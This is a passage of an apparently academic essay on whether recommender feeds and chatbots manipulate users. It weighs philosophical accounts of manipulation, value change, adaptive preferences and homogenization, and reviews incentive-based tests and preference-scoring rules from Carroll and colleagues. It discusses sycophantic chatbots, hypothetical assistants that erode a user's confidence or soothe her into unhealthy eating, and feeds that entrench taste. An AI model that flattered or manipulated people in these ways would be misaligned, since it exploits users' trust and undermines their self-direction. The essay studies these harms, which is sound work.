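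The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of causing mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is akrasia, which means acting against your own better judgement. The parents buy the phone although they still think it is a bad idea. Someone who scrolls through a feed for two hours after planning to stop at half an hour may be making the same kind of mistake. But parents who decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone haven't obviously made a mistake, and their son still seems to have manipulated them.

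### Hidden influence and careless influence

An account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum has been especially influential in work on online manipulation. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities" (quoted in Carroll et al., 2023). A vulnerability might be a tendency to accept preselected options. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The argument for this account is that hidden influence threatens people's autonomy, because they can't consent to it and may not be able to resist it.

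Guilt trips are also a problem for this view. You can know that your mother is trying to make you feel guilty and still feel guilty enough to visit her. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) raises a similar doubt about Netflix's auto-play and Facebook's newsfeed, since many users presumably know what these features are for. Defenders of the view could answer that people know this in general but stop thinking about it while using the features, or that the companies are at least trying to hide it.

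Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, thinks that philosophers have concentrated too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to care about. He argues that a manipulator is careless about whether his influence reveals reasons, meaning whether it helps the other person to recognize the reasons she has and act on them. To avoid manipulating her, he has to meet two conditions:

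- If his method hadn't revealed reasons to her, he would have chosen a different one.
- The method he chooses does reveal reasons to her.

Klenk compares manipulators with bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. His account covers Iago, the nagging teenager and the man with the journal. It also covers a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, because he would have used any arrangement that worked. The trickery account has trouble with this case, since the manager isn't trying to give the pupils any faulty mental state.

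The second condition seems too strict as it stands. A well-meaning teacher whose explanation confuses her class hasn't manipulated anyone, even though she hasn't revealed any reasons.

### Verdicts on the feed, the shop and the chatbot

In the simplest version of each case, the system learned only from user feedback. The feed keeps giving the listener ambient music only because she is likely to play it to the end. The shop shows every customer the same few lamps, truthfully labelled as popular. The chatbot writes good emails whenever a woman asks for them, and after a year she can't write them herself.

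| Account | Music feed | Shop | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Unclear: she can skip songs, but can't see what the feed leaves out | No: customers can read the label and weigh it up | No: she asks for each email |
| Trickery | No: it gives her no false belief | No: the label is true | No: the emails are as good as they seem |
| Pressure | No: skipping a song costs her nothing | No: customers can ignore the lamps | No: she can leave without a fuss |
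| Hidden exploitation of vulnerabilities | Only if someone means to exploit her inertia | No: the influence is in plain view | Only if someone secretly means to exploit her dislike of writing |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes: it would play anything that got plays | Yes: it would show anything that sold | Yes: it would write anything that earned approval |

Small changes to the cases would turn several of these answers into yes. If the chatbot told the woman that her own drafts sounded childish when they were fine, it would be tricking her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on yours. If the chatbot acted hurt whenever she said goodbye, that would be pressure. The feed would be tricking the listener if it led her to think that the service had hardly any good jazz. And if the flattering chatbots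 in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues made people surer that they were right than they should have been, they gave those people a faulty mental state. (All of this leaves aside whether software can intend anything.)

On the carelessness account, every case counts as manipulation because the reward depended only on use or approval. So would a feed that introduced the listener to her favourite record, since it would have played anything else she was as likely to finish. Klenk accepts similar verdicts about people, and thinks lovers and parents often manipulate without doing anything wrong. But if every feed trained on clicks manipulates its users, the word no longer distinguishes the feeds we should worry about. The account is more useful for comparing ways of training a chatbot. A chatbot whose reward also depends on accuracy has at least some tendency to give people good reasons, while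 one trained only on thumbs-up does so only where good reasons happen to be popular.

The music feed comes closer to manipulation on an older account than on most of those in the table. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes the political theorist Alan Ware's view that manipulation can consist of restricting someone's alternatives without her knowing or understanding it. A feed that never offers jazz does roughly that. Noggle suggests that manipulating someone's situation is like setting a trap, which closes off options, whereas a trick gets her to choose one option without removing the others. The feed is a weak trap, because the listener can always type "jazz" into the search box.

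### Keeping someone in a habit

In the same article, Noggle describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do something they were "not initially inclined to do". Read strictly, this rules out reinforcement. The listener was inclined to play ambient music in January and still is in December, so the feed hasn't got her to do anything new.

Suppose a man has watched short videos every night for three years and is about to give them up. The app sends him a notification that falsely suggests an old friend is waiting for a reply. He opens the app, and the habit lasts another year. The app tricked him, and most people would say it manipulated him, even though he kept doing what he was initially inclined to do.

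Perhaps "initially" should mean just before the influence. The phrase would then cover him if he had already decided to delete the app when the notification arrived, because he was already inclined to stop. It still wouldn't cover him if he was a day away from deciding, and it would be odd if the same false notification counted as manipulation only after he had decided.

In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The entry treats this as manipulation even though Irving is only holding Tonya to a decision she had already made, and it discusses whether what he does is wrong.

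Noggle probably didn't intend the strict reading. He uses the phrase when commenting on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined power as the ability to get someone to do something he "would not otherwise do". Noggle also discusses Robert Goodin's idea of a person's "putative will", the choice he would have made without the manipulation. Both wordings compare what someone does with what he would have done, rather than with what he did before. They cover the man with the videos and, if we can agree on a baseline, they can also cover the listener who would have drifted towards jazz. Noggle's own accounts, which refer to faulty mental states and mistakes, don't require any change in behaviour.

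Asking what someone would otherwise have done can also give the wrong answer. If the man would have kept watching without the false notification, the notification made no difference to his behaviour, but it was still a trick. Gorin mentions the opposite case, a thought experiment by Frankfurt in which Black is ready to control Jones's brain if necessary, but Jones does what Black wants on his own. Black never intervenes, so he doesn't manipulate Jones. Similarly, a feed hasn't manipulated a listener if it would have steered her back to ambient music had she strayed, but she never did.

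### Testing a system for manipulation

In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They consider how researchers could test an AI system for each, but they don't settle on a definition.

Researchers can look for incentives to influence people by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Part of the diagram for a music feed might be

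$$a_t \rightarrow s_{t+1} \rightarrow r_{t+1},$$

where $a_t$ is the song it plays now, $s_{t+1}$ is the listener's taste afterwards and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the next song. If training counts that later reward, the feed has an incentive to control her taste. The diagram doesn't show whether it would gain by changing her taste or by keeping it the same. Researchers also have to decide what to include, and it may be hard to separate a person's preferences from her beliefs. They should look at the training data as well as the reward, since a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet.

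An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained system could, with a great deal of luck, manipulate someone.

Covertness is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to influence them. The simplest test is to ask them, but they may misunderstand the system, and asking whether a feed has changed them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test whether people understand the feed well enough to predict what it will do. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call a known influence persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if the person doesn't. But some known influences that people don't accept don't seem coercive. For example, parents who resent their son's nagging and give in to it could still have said no.

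Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm under which a system harms someone if she would have been better off overall had it not acted. Applying this definition requires a baseline and a judgement about what is good for her. A company could leave some of that judgement to its users by asking how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of any changes in themselves. The later question wouldn't help much with entrenchment, because a listener whose taste has stayed the same has no change to judge.

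It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be harmful. Changing the default on organ donation forms can greatly increase registrations, and someone could call this beneficial manipulation. But if we don't require harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation, a program that puts maths exercises in order to help pupils learn is manipulating them.

### Can software intend to manipulate?

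Many definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to have intentions, and software arguably has none. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologize for manipulating someone and add that you hadn't realized you were doing it. If manipulation has to be intentional, a music feed may only be a tool that a human manipulator could use.

Some researchers reply by defining intention in terms of how a system works, without claiming that it has a mind. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Without such a condition, a system that happened on a harmful trick once while trying out random actions could count as a manipulator. They also describe a definition by Henry Ashton, one of the paper's authors, which he based on ideas from criminal law. A system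 intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result;
- the result benefits it.

A feed that plans ahead could meet all four conditions. It could have played jazz, its logs show that the listener is sticking with ambient, its model predicts that more ambient will keep her there, and keeping her there increases its reward. A feed trained only on the next click might entrench her taste just as much, but it wouldn't intend to, because it doesn't predict her later taste.

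Researchers struggle to check what a system foresees, because many systems have no separate model of the world to inspect. They can instead change what the system's actions do and see whether it adapts, an approach based on work by Kenton and colleagues. Suppose engineers train a feed on simulated listeners whose taste stays the same only if they occasionally hear a dull folk song. A feed trained only on the next click gains nothing by playing the song. If another feed learns to play it, and stops when the engineers remove the song's effect on taste, then its behaviour depends on that effect and not just on what listeners enjoy.

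A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the feed has real intentions. Whether it does may not matter much for predicting its behaviour, but it does matter for blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that they aren't making claims about a system's mind or moral status, and that its designers remain responsible for making it safe.

This suggests looking for the manipulator among the designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The entry considers calling the algorithm manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from using such methods. Baron similarly thinks that a manipulator only needs to aim at getting someone to do something and be reckless about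 the means.

By that standard, the ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a borderline case. OpenAI hadn't set out to flatter anyone, but it released the update despite some testers' doubts. A company that trained on thumbs-up ratings in the same way today, without testing for flattery, would have less of an excuse.

When several people design a product, it can be hard to say whose state of mind determines whether it is manipulative. Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and asks whose opinion of its arguments matters. Similarly, the engineer who chose a feed's reward may never have met the person who wrote its notifications. Carelessness is easier to attribute to a whole company, because everyone there may have failed to ask whether the product helps people see their reasons.

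Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks what it takes to be manipulated rather than what it takes to manipulate, which avoids the question of machine intent. If Iago had been an android, the way Othello came to his belief would have been just as wrong. Klenk proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Enoch, a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with little besides a piano, and she comes to love playing. The kidnapping is an injustice, but Klenk doesn't think her love of the piano is manipulated, since she could have acquired it in similar circumstances without any injustice.

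This account isn't much help in deciding whether the ambient listener has a complaint. We would first need to know whether the feed did her an injustice, which is what we hoped the idea of manipulation would help us find out.

### Manipulation without a target

The shop could be manipulating its customers even though nobody there picks one out and tries to change her mind. Noggle's examples of manipulation include the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a war. If the advertisement manipulated voters, it did so without singling any of them out. Similarly, a shop that labelled slow-selling lamps as bestsellers would manipulate every customer who bought one because of the label, and their living rooms might look more alike as a result.

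The similarity itself is harder to classify because it is a relation between customers. Suppose a woman buys the lamp she would have bought anyway, and her neighbours then buy the same one because of the false label. Her purchases now overlap more with theirs, though nobody has influenced her.

Gerrymandering is a better model for manipulating a group as a whole. A party redraws the boundaries of electoral districts and wins more seats without changing anyone's vote. Noggle describes this as manipulating a situation rather than anyone's mind, although he suggests that "power grab" might be a better name for it. But gerrymanderers want the collective result, whereas the shop's owners want to sell lamps and would have been just as pleased if every customer had bought a different one.

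The case would be different if somebody wanted people to be alike. A government might have a national chatbot give everyone the same slanted account of a war so that nobody would hear a neighbour question it. The news site simulated by Krueger and colleagues falls in between, because training could reward uniformity even if no employee wanted it. But some of the uniformity came from users leaving, and a site doesn't manipulate people by boring them until they leave.

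### Which verdicts depend on the definition?

The clearest case of manipulation is a chatbot whose remarks make a woman doubt her own writing so that she keeps coming back. It tricks her, hides what it is doing and exploits her insecurity, and it doesn't help her see what reasons she has. Philosophers who emphasize pressure can agree, since most of them accept that manipulation takes other forms. The only serious doubt about calling this manipulation is whether anyone intended it, which is a smaller problem if the chatbot's designers knew that training rewarded such remarks.

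There is nearly as much agreement that homogenization isn't manipulation in itself. Even on the carelessness account, the shop is manipulative because of how it chooses which lamps to show, and it would be just as manipulative if its customers all bought different ones. Dependence on a chatbot that simply writes good emails isn't manipulation on most accounts either, unless someone is secretly exploiting the user.

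Whether the ambient listener is being manipulated depends much more on the definition. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation, so influences can be more or less manipulative. The features that count include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want. The feed isn't transparent about what it leaves out, but it may not exploit any particular weakness, and the listener is happy with her music. On this view, the feed is probably somewhat manipulative, but much less so than the chatbot that undermines a woman's confidence.

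Anne Barnhill suggests that in much of applied ethics we don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify the feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulation, and ask whether that feature is a problem. In the listener's case, the feature is that the feed kept her away from music that would have changed her taste.

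## If it is not manipulation, is anything wrong with it?

A feed might wrong a listener by keeping her away from music that would have changed her taste, whether or not we call that manipulation. But it might also just be serving her well, and anyone who objects on her behalf has to answer the case for that view.

### The case for leaving her alone

The listener wanted ambient music in January, got it all year and still enjoyed it in December. Her taste may also be part of who she is. Someone who has loved the same band since she was fifteen may value the loyalty itself, and she would have more reason to object if a feed had gradually made her lose interest in the band.

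People's own choices also cause much of the narrowing, and it seems unfair to blame a feed for narrowness that comes from its user. When Liu and colleagues gave people balanced recommendations, the people still favoured videos from their own side. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, mention studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts is that algorithms in effect reflect preferences learned from users.

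Changing a listener's feed for her own good looks paternalistic. Suppose a company's managers think a good listener has broad tastes, so they add jazz she doesn't enjoy. They are putting their idea of how she should live above her own.

A defender of the feed can even admit that the listener would have drifted towards jazz without it. The defender can still argue that nobody owes her that taste, and that she has no reason to prefer it to the one she has.

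### When people choose what they don't want

This defence treats what people play as a sign of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how the two can differ. In their example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping somebody will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

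In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. While she is still interested, each item on a platform is worth $\bar{v}$ to her far-sighted self on average, and whatever else she could be doing is worth $W$. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that her far-sighted self wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the item tempts her impulsive self into another one, whatever her far-sighted self thinks. If she visits at all, the expected value of the visit to her far-sighted self, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are

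$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit she wants, and the second covers the part when she would rather stop but keeps going.

Take a video site with $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.2$, $q = 0.9$ and no temptation. A user watches 10 videos on average, and the visit is worth 2 more to her than the alternative. Now the site changes its videos and the average visit grows to 12. If the new videos hold her interest for longer, the visit is worth 2.4 more than the alternative. If they are only more tempting, she watches two videos she doesn't want, which cancels out her gain from the first ten. The site's records show an average of 12 videos in both cases.

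Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only temptation, the level that maximizes time on the platform leaves users with no net benefit, and any more would make them stop visiting altogether. The researchers also assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't come from greed.

The model assumes that the far-sighted self's preferences are the real ones, which isn't always obvious. A man who plans to read Proust on Sunday but watches a baking competition instead may have been fooling himself about wanting to read Proust. The model also leaves out how past use changes what people enjoy later, so it can explain why someone watches too much but not why their tastes get stuck.

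### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which a browser extension collected, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

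Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Both differences are small. Still, Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

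This result partly supports the defence. People also express a preference for their own side when asked what they want, which suggests that it isn't just an impulse that algorithms exploit. But there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the new ranking no longer increased people's exposure to their own side.

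Answering a survey question about a tweet isn't deep reflection either. In the long run, the algorithm also influences people's choices, because they tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

The defence therefore needs a small amendment: a feed does nothing wrong if it gives people what they want on reflection. The ambient listener's feed passes this test, because she would happily tell a researcher that she wants more ambient music. If the feed wrongs her, it can't be because she is dissatisfied.

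### Losing the chance to change

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The rule against preventing legitimate changes could cover the ambient listener even though her taste stayed the same.

Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it happens, not by whether the new values are better. She imagines three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender starts offering videos about it, and is obsessed within weeks.

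Daniel chose to explore jazz and could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any point, while Elsa mostly couldn't. Ammann therefore proposes that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it herself and can correct its course. Finley's case is ambiguous by this standard. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the recommender mainly served a company's interests, but watching videos is much easier to stop than leaving a cult.

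To explain why preventing legitimate change is wrong, Ammann describes a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from pursuing things that might change their values. Most people would call it authoritarian. She also uses John Stuart Mill's argument from *On Liberty* (1859). People have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so we are probably wrong about some of it now, and we should protect everyone's freedom to change their minds. Mill was defending free speech, but later commentators have applied the argument to people's plans for their lives.

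One could reply that the feed doesn't stop the listener from doing anything, since she can search for jazz whenever she likes.

But she may have no reason to. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) describes a puzzle about changing one's own values. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, the change is not her own doing. Callard's answer is that people can be guided by values they are still trying to acquire. Daniel did this when he suspected that jazz was worth the effort before he could hear why.

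Something has to make a listener suspect that jazz might be for her. A friend might play her a record, or a feed might include a song she didn't ask for. The search box is useful to Daniel, but not to a listener who has never had that suspicion. So a feed could prevent this kind of change without forbidding anything.

### When a simple measure takes over

Ammann's account of how people lose the ability to revise their values draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, often a number, from the people or institutions around her. For example, a woman takes up walking for her health and because she likes the woods, but a year later she mainly cares about her step count.

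The harm can grow because our values direct our attention. Once she is counting steps, she pays less attention to the woods, so she is less likely to notice that the count leaves out something she cared about. Ammann worries that AI will make this worse by pursuing such measures more effectively and in more areas of life. Ammann gives the example of George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant only looks for hobbies that fit his existing values, he is less likely to discover a hobby that would give him new values.

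Someone who starts writing posts to get likes is a clearer case of value capture than someone listening to the music feed. The feed's training rewards plays, but the listener never sees that number and doesn't try to increase it. The feed could still do the second kind of damage by making the listener less likely to come across anything that would make her reconsider.

### Does every environment do this?

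One problem for Ammann's account is that people acquire many of their values without choosing them. Children don't choose the religion they are raised in, and many people like a band because they happened to hear one of its songs in a taxi. If these changes are legitimate, Finley's probably is too, but if they are all illegitimate, calling a change illegitimate is a much weaker criticism. Ammann calls her account preliminary and wants to test it on parenting and education.

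The problem is worse when nothing changes, because every environment prevents countless changes. Some people never come to love Mahler because their village has no orchestra. If the listener had spent the year on jazz, she might have missed out on folk. Her complaint has to be about more than the feed preventing one change.

One answer is that the feed gives a company power over her. Ammann appeals to the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone can exercise arbitrary power over them, even if that person is kind. The village has no such power over its residents, but a company might have it when it decides what millions of people hear by rules they can neither inspect nor challenge.

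If this is the real objection, two feeds could play the same songs and only one of them would wrong the listener. A feed that let her see and change how it chose music would give the company less arbitrary power over her, even if she never changed the settings. But the objection isn't very strong for music, since she can switch to another service or turn on the radio. It would be much stronger if one assistant chose her news and hobbies and helped her decide which friends to see.

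Some people also don't want to change. A vegetarian may hope she never comes to enjoy steak, and ask her assistant not to suggest steakhouses. Unlike the ambient listener, who never asked to be kept as she was, the vegetarian is directing her own life and can withdraw her request whenever she likes, so Ammann's criterion can allow it.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to explain adaptive preferences. Elster distinguishes someone who deliberately learns to want what he can have from someone like the fox, whose wants change without his intending it. The fox is a problem for any view on which getting what you want is enough. On such a view, we could do right by him simply by keeping the grapes out of reach until he stopped wanting them.

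Martha Nussbaum has applied the idea to serious injustice. Women who have never had enough food or any schooling may not complain, but Nussbaum argues that this doesn't show that their society treats them fairly, and that we should ask what they are able to do and be. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that makes a similar point about how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience.

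A chatbot might produce a clearer adaptive preference than a music feed. Imagine a sociable woman who moves to a new city, knows nobody, and starts talking to a chatbot every evening. She stops ringing her old friends. A year later, a lot like the fox with the grapes, she says that people are tiring and that she never much liked going out.

Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that many preferences of this kind are rational. A footballer who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess has adapted to his options, and it would be insulting to tell him that his love of chess isn't really his. Bruckner distinguishes worthwhile adaptive preferences from the fox's by how the person herself appraises them. If the listener knew how her feed had influenced her and was still glad to love ambient, her preference would presumably count as worthwhile.

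But her appraisal depends on the same narrow experience as her taste. We could try asking what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this works for some changes. If she wrongly believes the service has no good jazz, we can correct her and see what she then wants. But they point out that when people's values themselves change, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

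Much the same seems true of musical taste. She might come to love either jazz or polka after three months of listening to it. There may be no fact about which is her informed taste, so it is hard to call ambient a mistake.

Nussbaum doesn't face this difficulty because hunger and lack of schooling are bad for people whether or not they mind. A year without friends might be bad in that way too, but a year without jazz isn't, so the charge of adaptive preference is much stronger against some kinds of dependence than against a narrow taste in music. The charge also brings back the worry about paternalism, because whoever decides which losses people shouldn't adapt to will have to defend that decision to people who have adapted and are happy.

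### A loss that nobody feels

Homogenization could be bad even if it leaves every individual satisfied. Suppose a city has 40 jazz fans, and its only jazz club needs 30 of them to stay open. A recommender introduces 15 of the fans to electronic music, which they like just as much, so they stop going to the club and it closes. The other 25 are annoyed, but they soon find something else through their feeds, and by the end of the year all 40 are content. But nobody in the city can hear live jazz any more, and a teenager who would have taken up the saxophone after wandering into the club never takes it up.

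One reason to care about this loss of variety comes from Mill, who thought that people find out how to live well partly by seeing others try different ways of living. Milli and colleagues note that a ranking algorithm can also change what people produce, because it rewards some kinds of content more than others. If a city's musicians all learn that only one style gets plays, even listeners who ignore recommendations will have less to choose from.

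Variety in beliefs also helps people catch mistakes. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a population that shares one chatbot can become confident in something false. Someone who got her information elsewhere might notice the error and tell the others.

A sceptic might say that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, and that nobody in the city is worse off. The teenager took up the guitar instead and loves it. This is fairly convincing about music but less so about beliefs. People who have lost the means of noticing their mistakes are worse off even before they make one, just as a family is worse off when its smoke alarm stops working, whether or not there is a fire.

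Convergence can also be good. It is good that nearly everyone now believes smoking causes cancer, and a television series the whole office watches gives people something to talk about. So the amount of variety matters less than what people vary in.

Individual and collective variety can also move in opposite directions, as they did with Spotify's podcasts. In a case like that, someone who objects to both narrowing and homogenization would have to decide which matters more.

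It may also be impossible to find anyone who did something wrong. The 15 fans who switched to electronic music each followed a recommendation and liked the result. Similarly, no single driver makes the air unhealthy. But people can usually tell when the air is bad, whereas the 40 former jazz fans would rate the recommender highly.

The Twitter results suggest that even following users' considered preferences could cause a loss like this. If every user got the tweets they said they wanted, many might see less of what their political opponents think. They might all be happier with their feeds but understand one another less.

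### Alice and her assistant

Many of these disputes would disappear if influence were legitimate whenever people later approved of it. Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice is a good test of this idea. Alice has health problems, and her AI assistant soothed her worries until she was content to eat badly.

In the simplest version of the story, Alice tells the assistant to forget her instruction to refuse unhealthy food, and it has to choose between her original request and her new one. The case is harder when the assistant soothes her, because she endorses what it did, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

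Alice's approval doesn't show that the assistant treated her well, because the assistant produced that approval. If it could have made her equally happy with salad or fried chicken, her happiness with fried chicken is no evidence that it chose well. Elsa presumably approves of her cult too. Carroll and colleagues warn that training a system on people's final judgements gives it something like "carte blanche" to influence them.

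But later approval must count for something. Plenty of adults are grateful for piano lessons they hated as children. Diana, too, was glad afterwards that her AI trainer had nudged her off the couch.

Alice's earlier judgement can be wrong as well. Suppose her fear of unhealthy food was a symptom of an eating disorder, and the assistant gradually helped her relax about it. Just as before, she objected at first, the assistant soothed her, and she now approves. Most people would call this good treatment. We should judge the influence by whether she is healthier, whether the assistant told her the truth, and whether she could have resisted, none of which we can infer from her approval.

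Her approval would mean more if we told her how the assistant had calmed her, why its training rewarded this, and what her diet was doing to her arteries. Kanwal and Tran propose a standard along these lines. They want AI's influence to empower people without manipulating them, and to leave them with coherent values that fit the evidence and that they endorse on reflection.

This would catch an assistant that had lied to Alice, but it might miss one that had changed what she cares about, because she would be reflecting with a mind the assistant had shaped. After a year of being soothed, she might hear about her arteries and not be concerned.

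Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, which they call unambiguous desirability. A system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is how good she would expect policy $\pi$ to be if she judged it by the preferences she has in state $\theta$. The rule protects Alice, since her original self objects to the soothing. But it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, because the Diana on the couch objects.

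The rule gives a stranger result for the ambient listener. Every version of her that ever exists is happy with the feed. But the feed still breaks the rule if she could have become a jazz lover, or a polka lover, who would have preferred it to do nothing.

### Whose judgement counts?

In Alice's case, the disagreement is between two selves who both exist, and we have to decide which to listen to. Those who side with her earlier self can argue that she gave her instruction precisely because she expected to be tempted, while those who side with her later self can argue that she is the one who now has to live with the diet.

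Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the option of giving some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves, but they raise two problems with it. It is unclear how much weight each self should get, and treating Alice as a series of separate selves ignores the fact that she is one person. When she told her assistant to refuse future requests, she was trying to run her own life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather judge an assistant by standards for a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to agree on. By those standards, an assistant that soothed a sick woman into eating badly would look terrible, while one that kept playing ambient music might look fine.

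The listener's case has no such disagreement, since she likes the feed in both January and December. Anyone who thinks the feed wronged her has to appeal to someone she might have become, to a more reflective version of herself, or to an ability she never used.

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether an unused ability matters. John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and wakes to find someone he longs to talk to. The door is locked, but he doesn't know this and has no wish to leave. Locke thought the man stays willingly but isn't free to leave.

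Suppose two women listen to the same ambient music all year and enjoy it equally. Neither ever shows any interest in jazz. At the first sign of it, the first woman's feed would have played more jazz, while the second woman's would have steered her back to ambient. No survey of the two women could detect this difference, and they are equally well off if only satisfaction matters, but the second woman lacks something if freedom matters in itself.

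In practice, the two sides needn't disagree so sharply. Nobody knows what a listener will want a few months from now. She may turn out to need the ability to change, so even someone who cares only about satisfaction has a reason to protect it. The two sides would still disagree about people who would certainly never need it.

When a loss is collective, the people with the best claim to complain may not know that they have one. The listener can waive only her own complaint, not the teenager's. Users, if asked, say they are satisfied. If the company speaks for the culture, it gets to decide how varied a whole city's taste should be, which is much more power than it had when it only recommended songs. A government could do it instead, and many governments already fund orchestras that too few people would otherwise support. But funding an orchestra doesn't change anyone's feed, and a government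 that decided what the feeds should play would need a better answer to the charge of paternalism than the company had.

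## What could designers and lawmakers do about it?

Penalizing a music feed whenever its listeners' tastes change would favor entrenching those tastes, while rewarding it for change would favor steering them. Most proposals for redesigning these systems try to avoid one of these problems without causing the other.

### Rules that neither steer nor freeze

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's is an example, since natural Bob never wants conspiracy theories and conspiracist Bob always does. The designer has to decide whose preferences count. Besides Bob's current, initial and final preferences, there are five other options:

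- The natural-shift rule scores each step by the preferences Bob would have had by then if the system had done nothing.
- The constrained rule uses his current preferences, but only allows policies under which his preferences develop just as they would have without the system.
- The myopic rule uses his current preferences and ignores everything after the next step.
- The privileged rule scores everything by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct, such as those he would have without cognitive biases.
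- ParetoUD takes the policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning no worse than doing nothing by any set of preferences he could come to have, and picks one that can't be improved by one set without getting worse by another.

In symbols, the natural-shift rule maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

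With the values from Bob's original example, these are the best policies over ten steps:

| Rule | If Bob starts in his natural state | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Show him one theory, then leave him alone |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Keep showing him theories |
| Privileged (natural Bob's preferences) | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
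| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The myopic rule never turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already is one, it keeps him that way. The natural-shift rule allows one theory because, whatever the system did, conspiracist Bob would still want it at the first step. The privileged rule depends entirely on the designer, and a designer who admired conspiracist Bob would get the opposite results.

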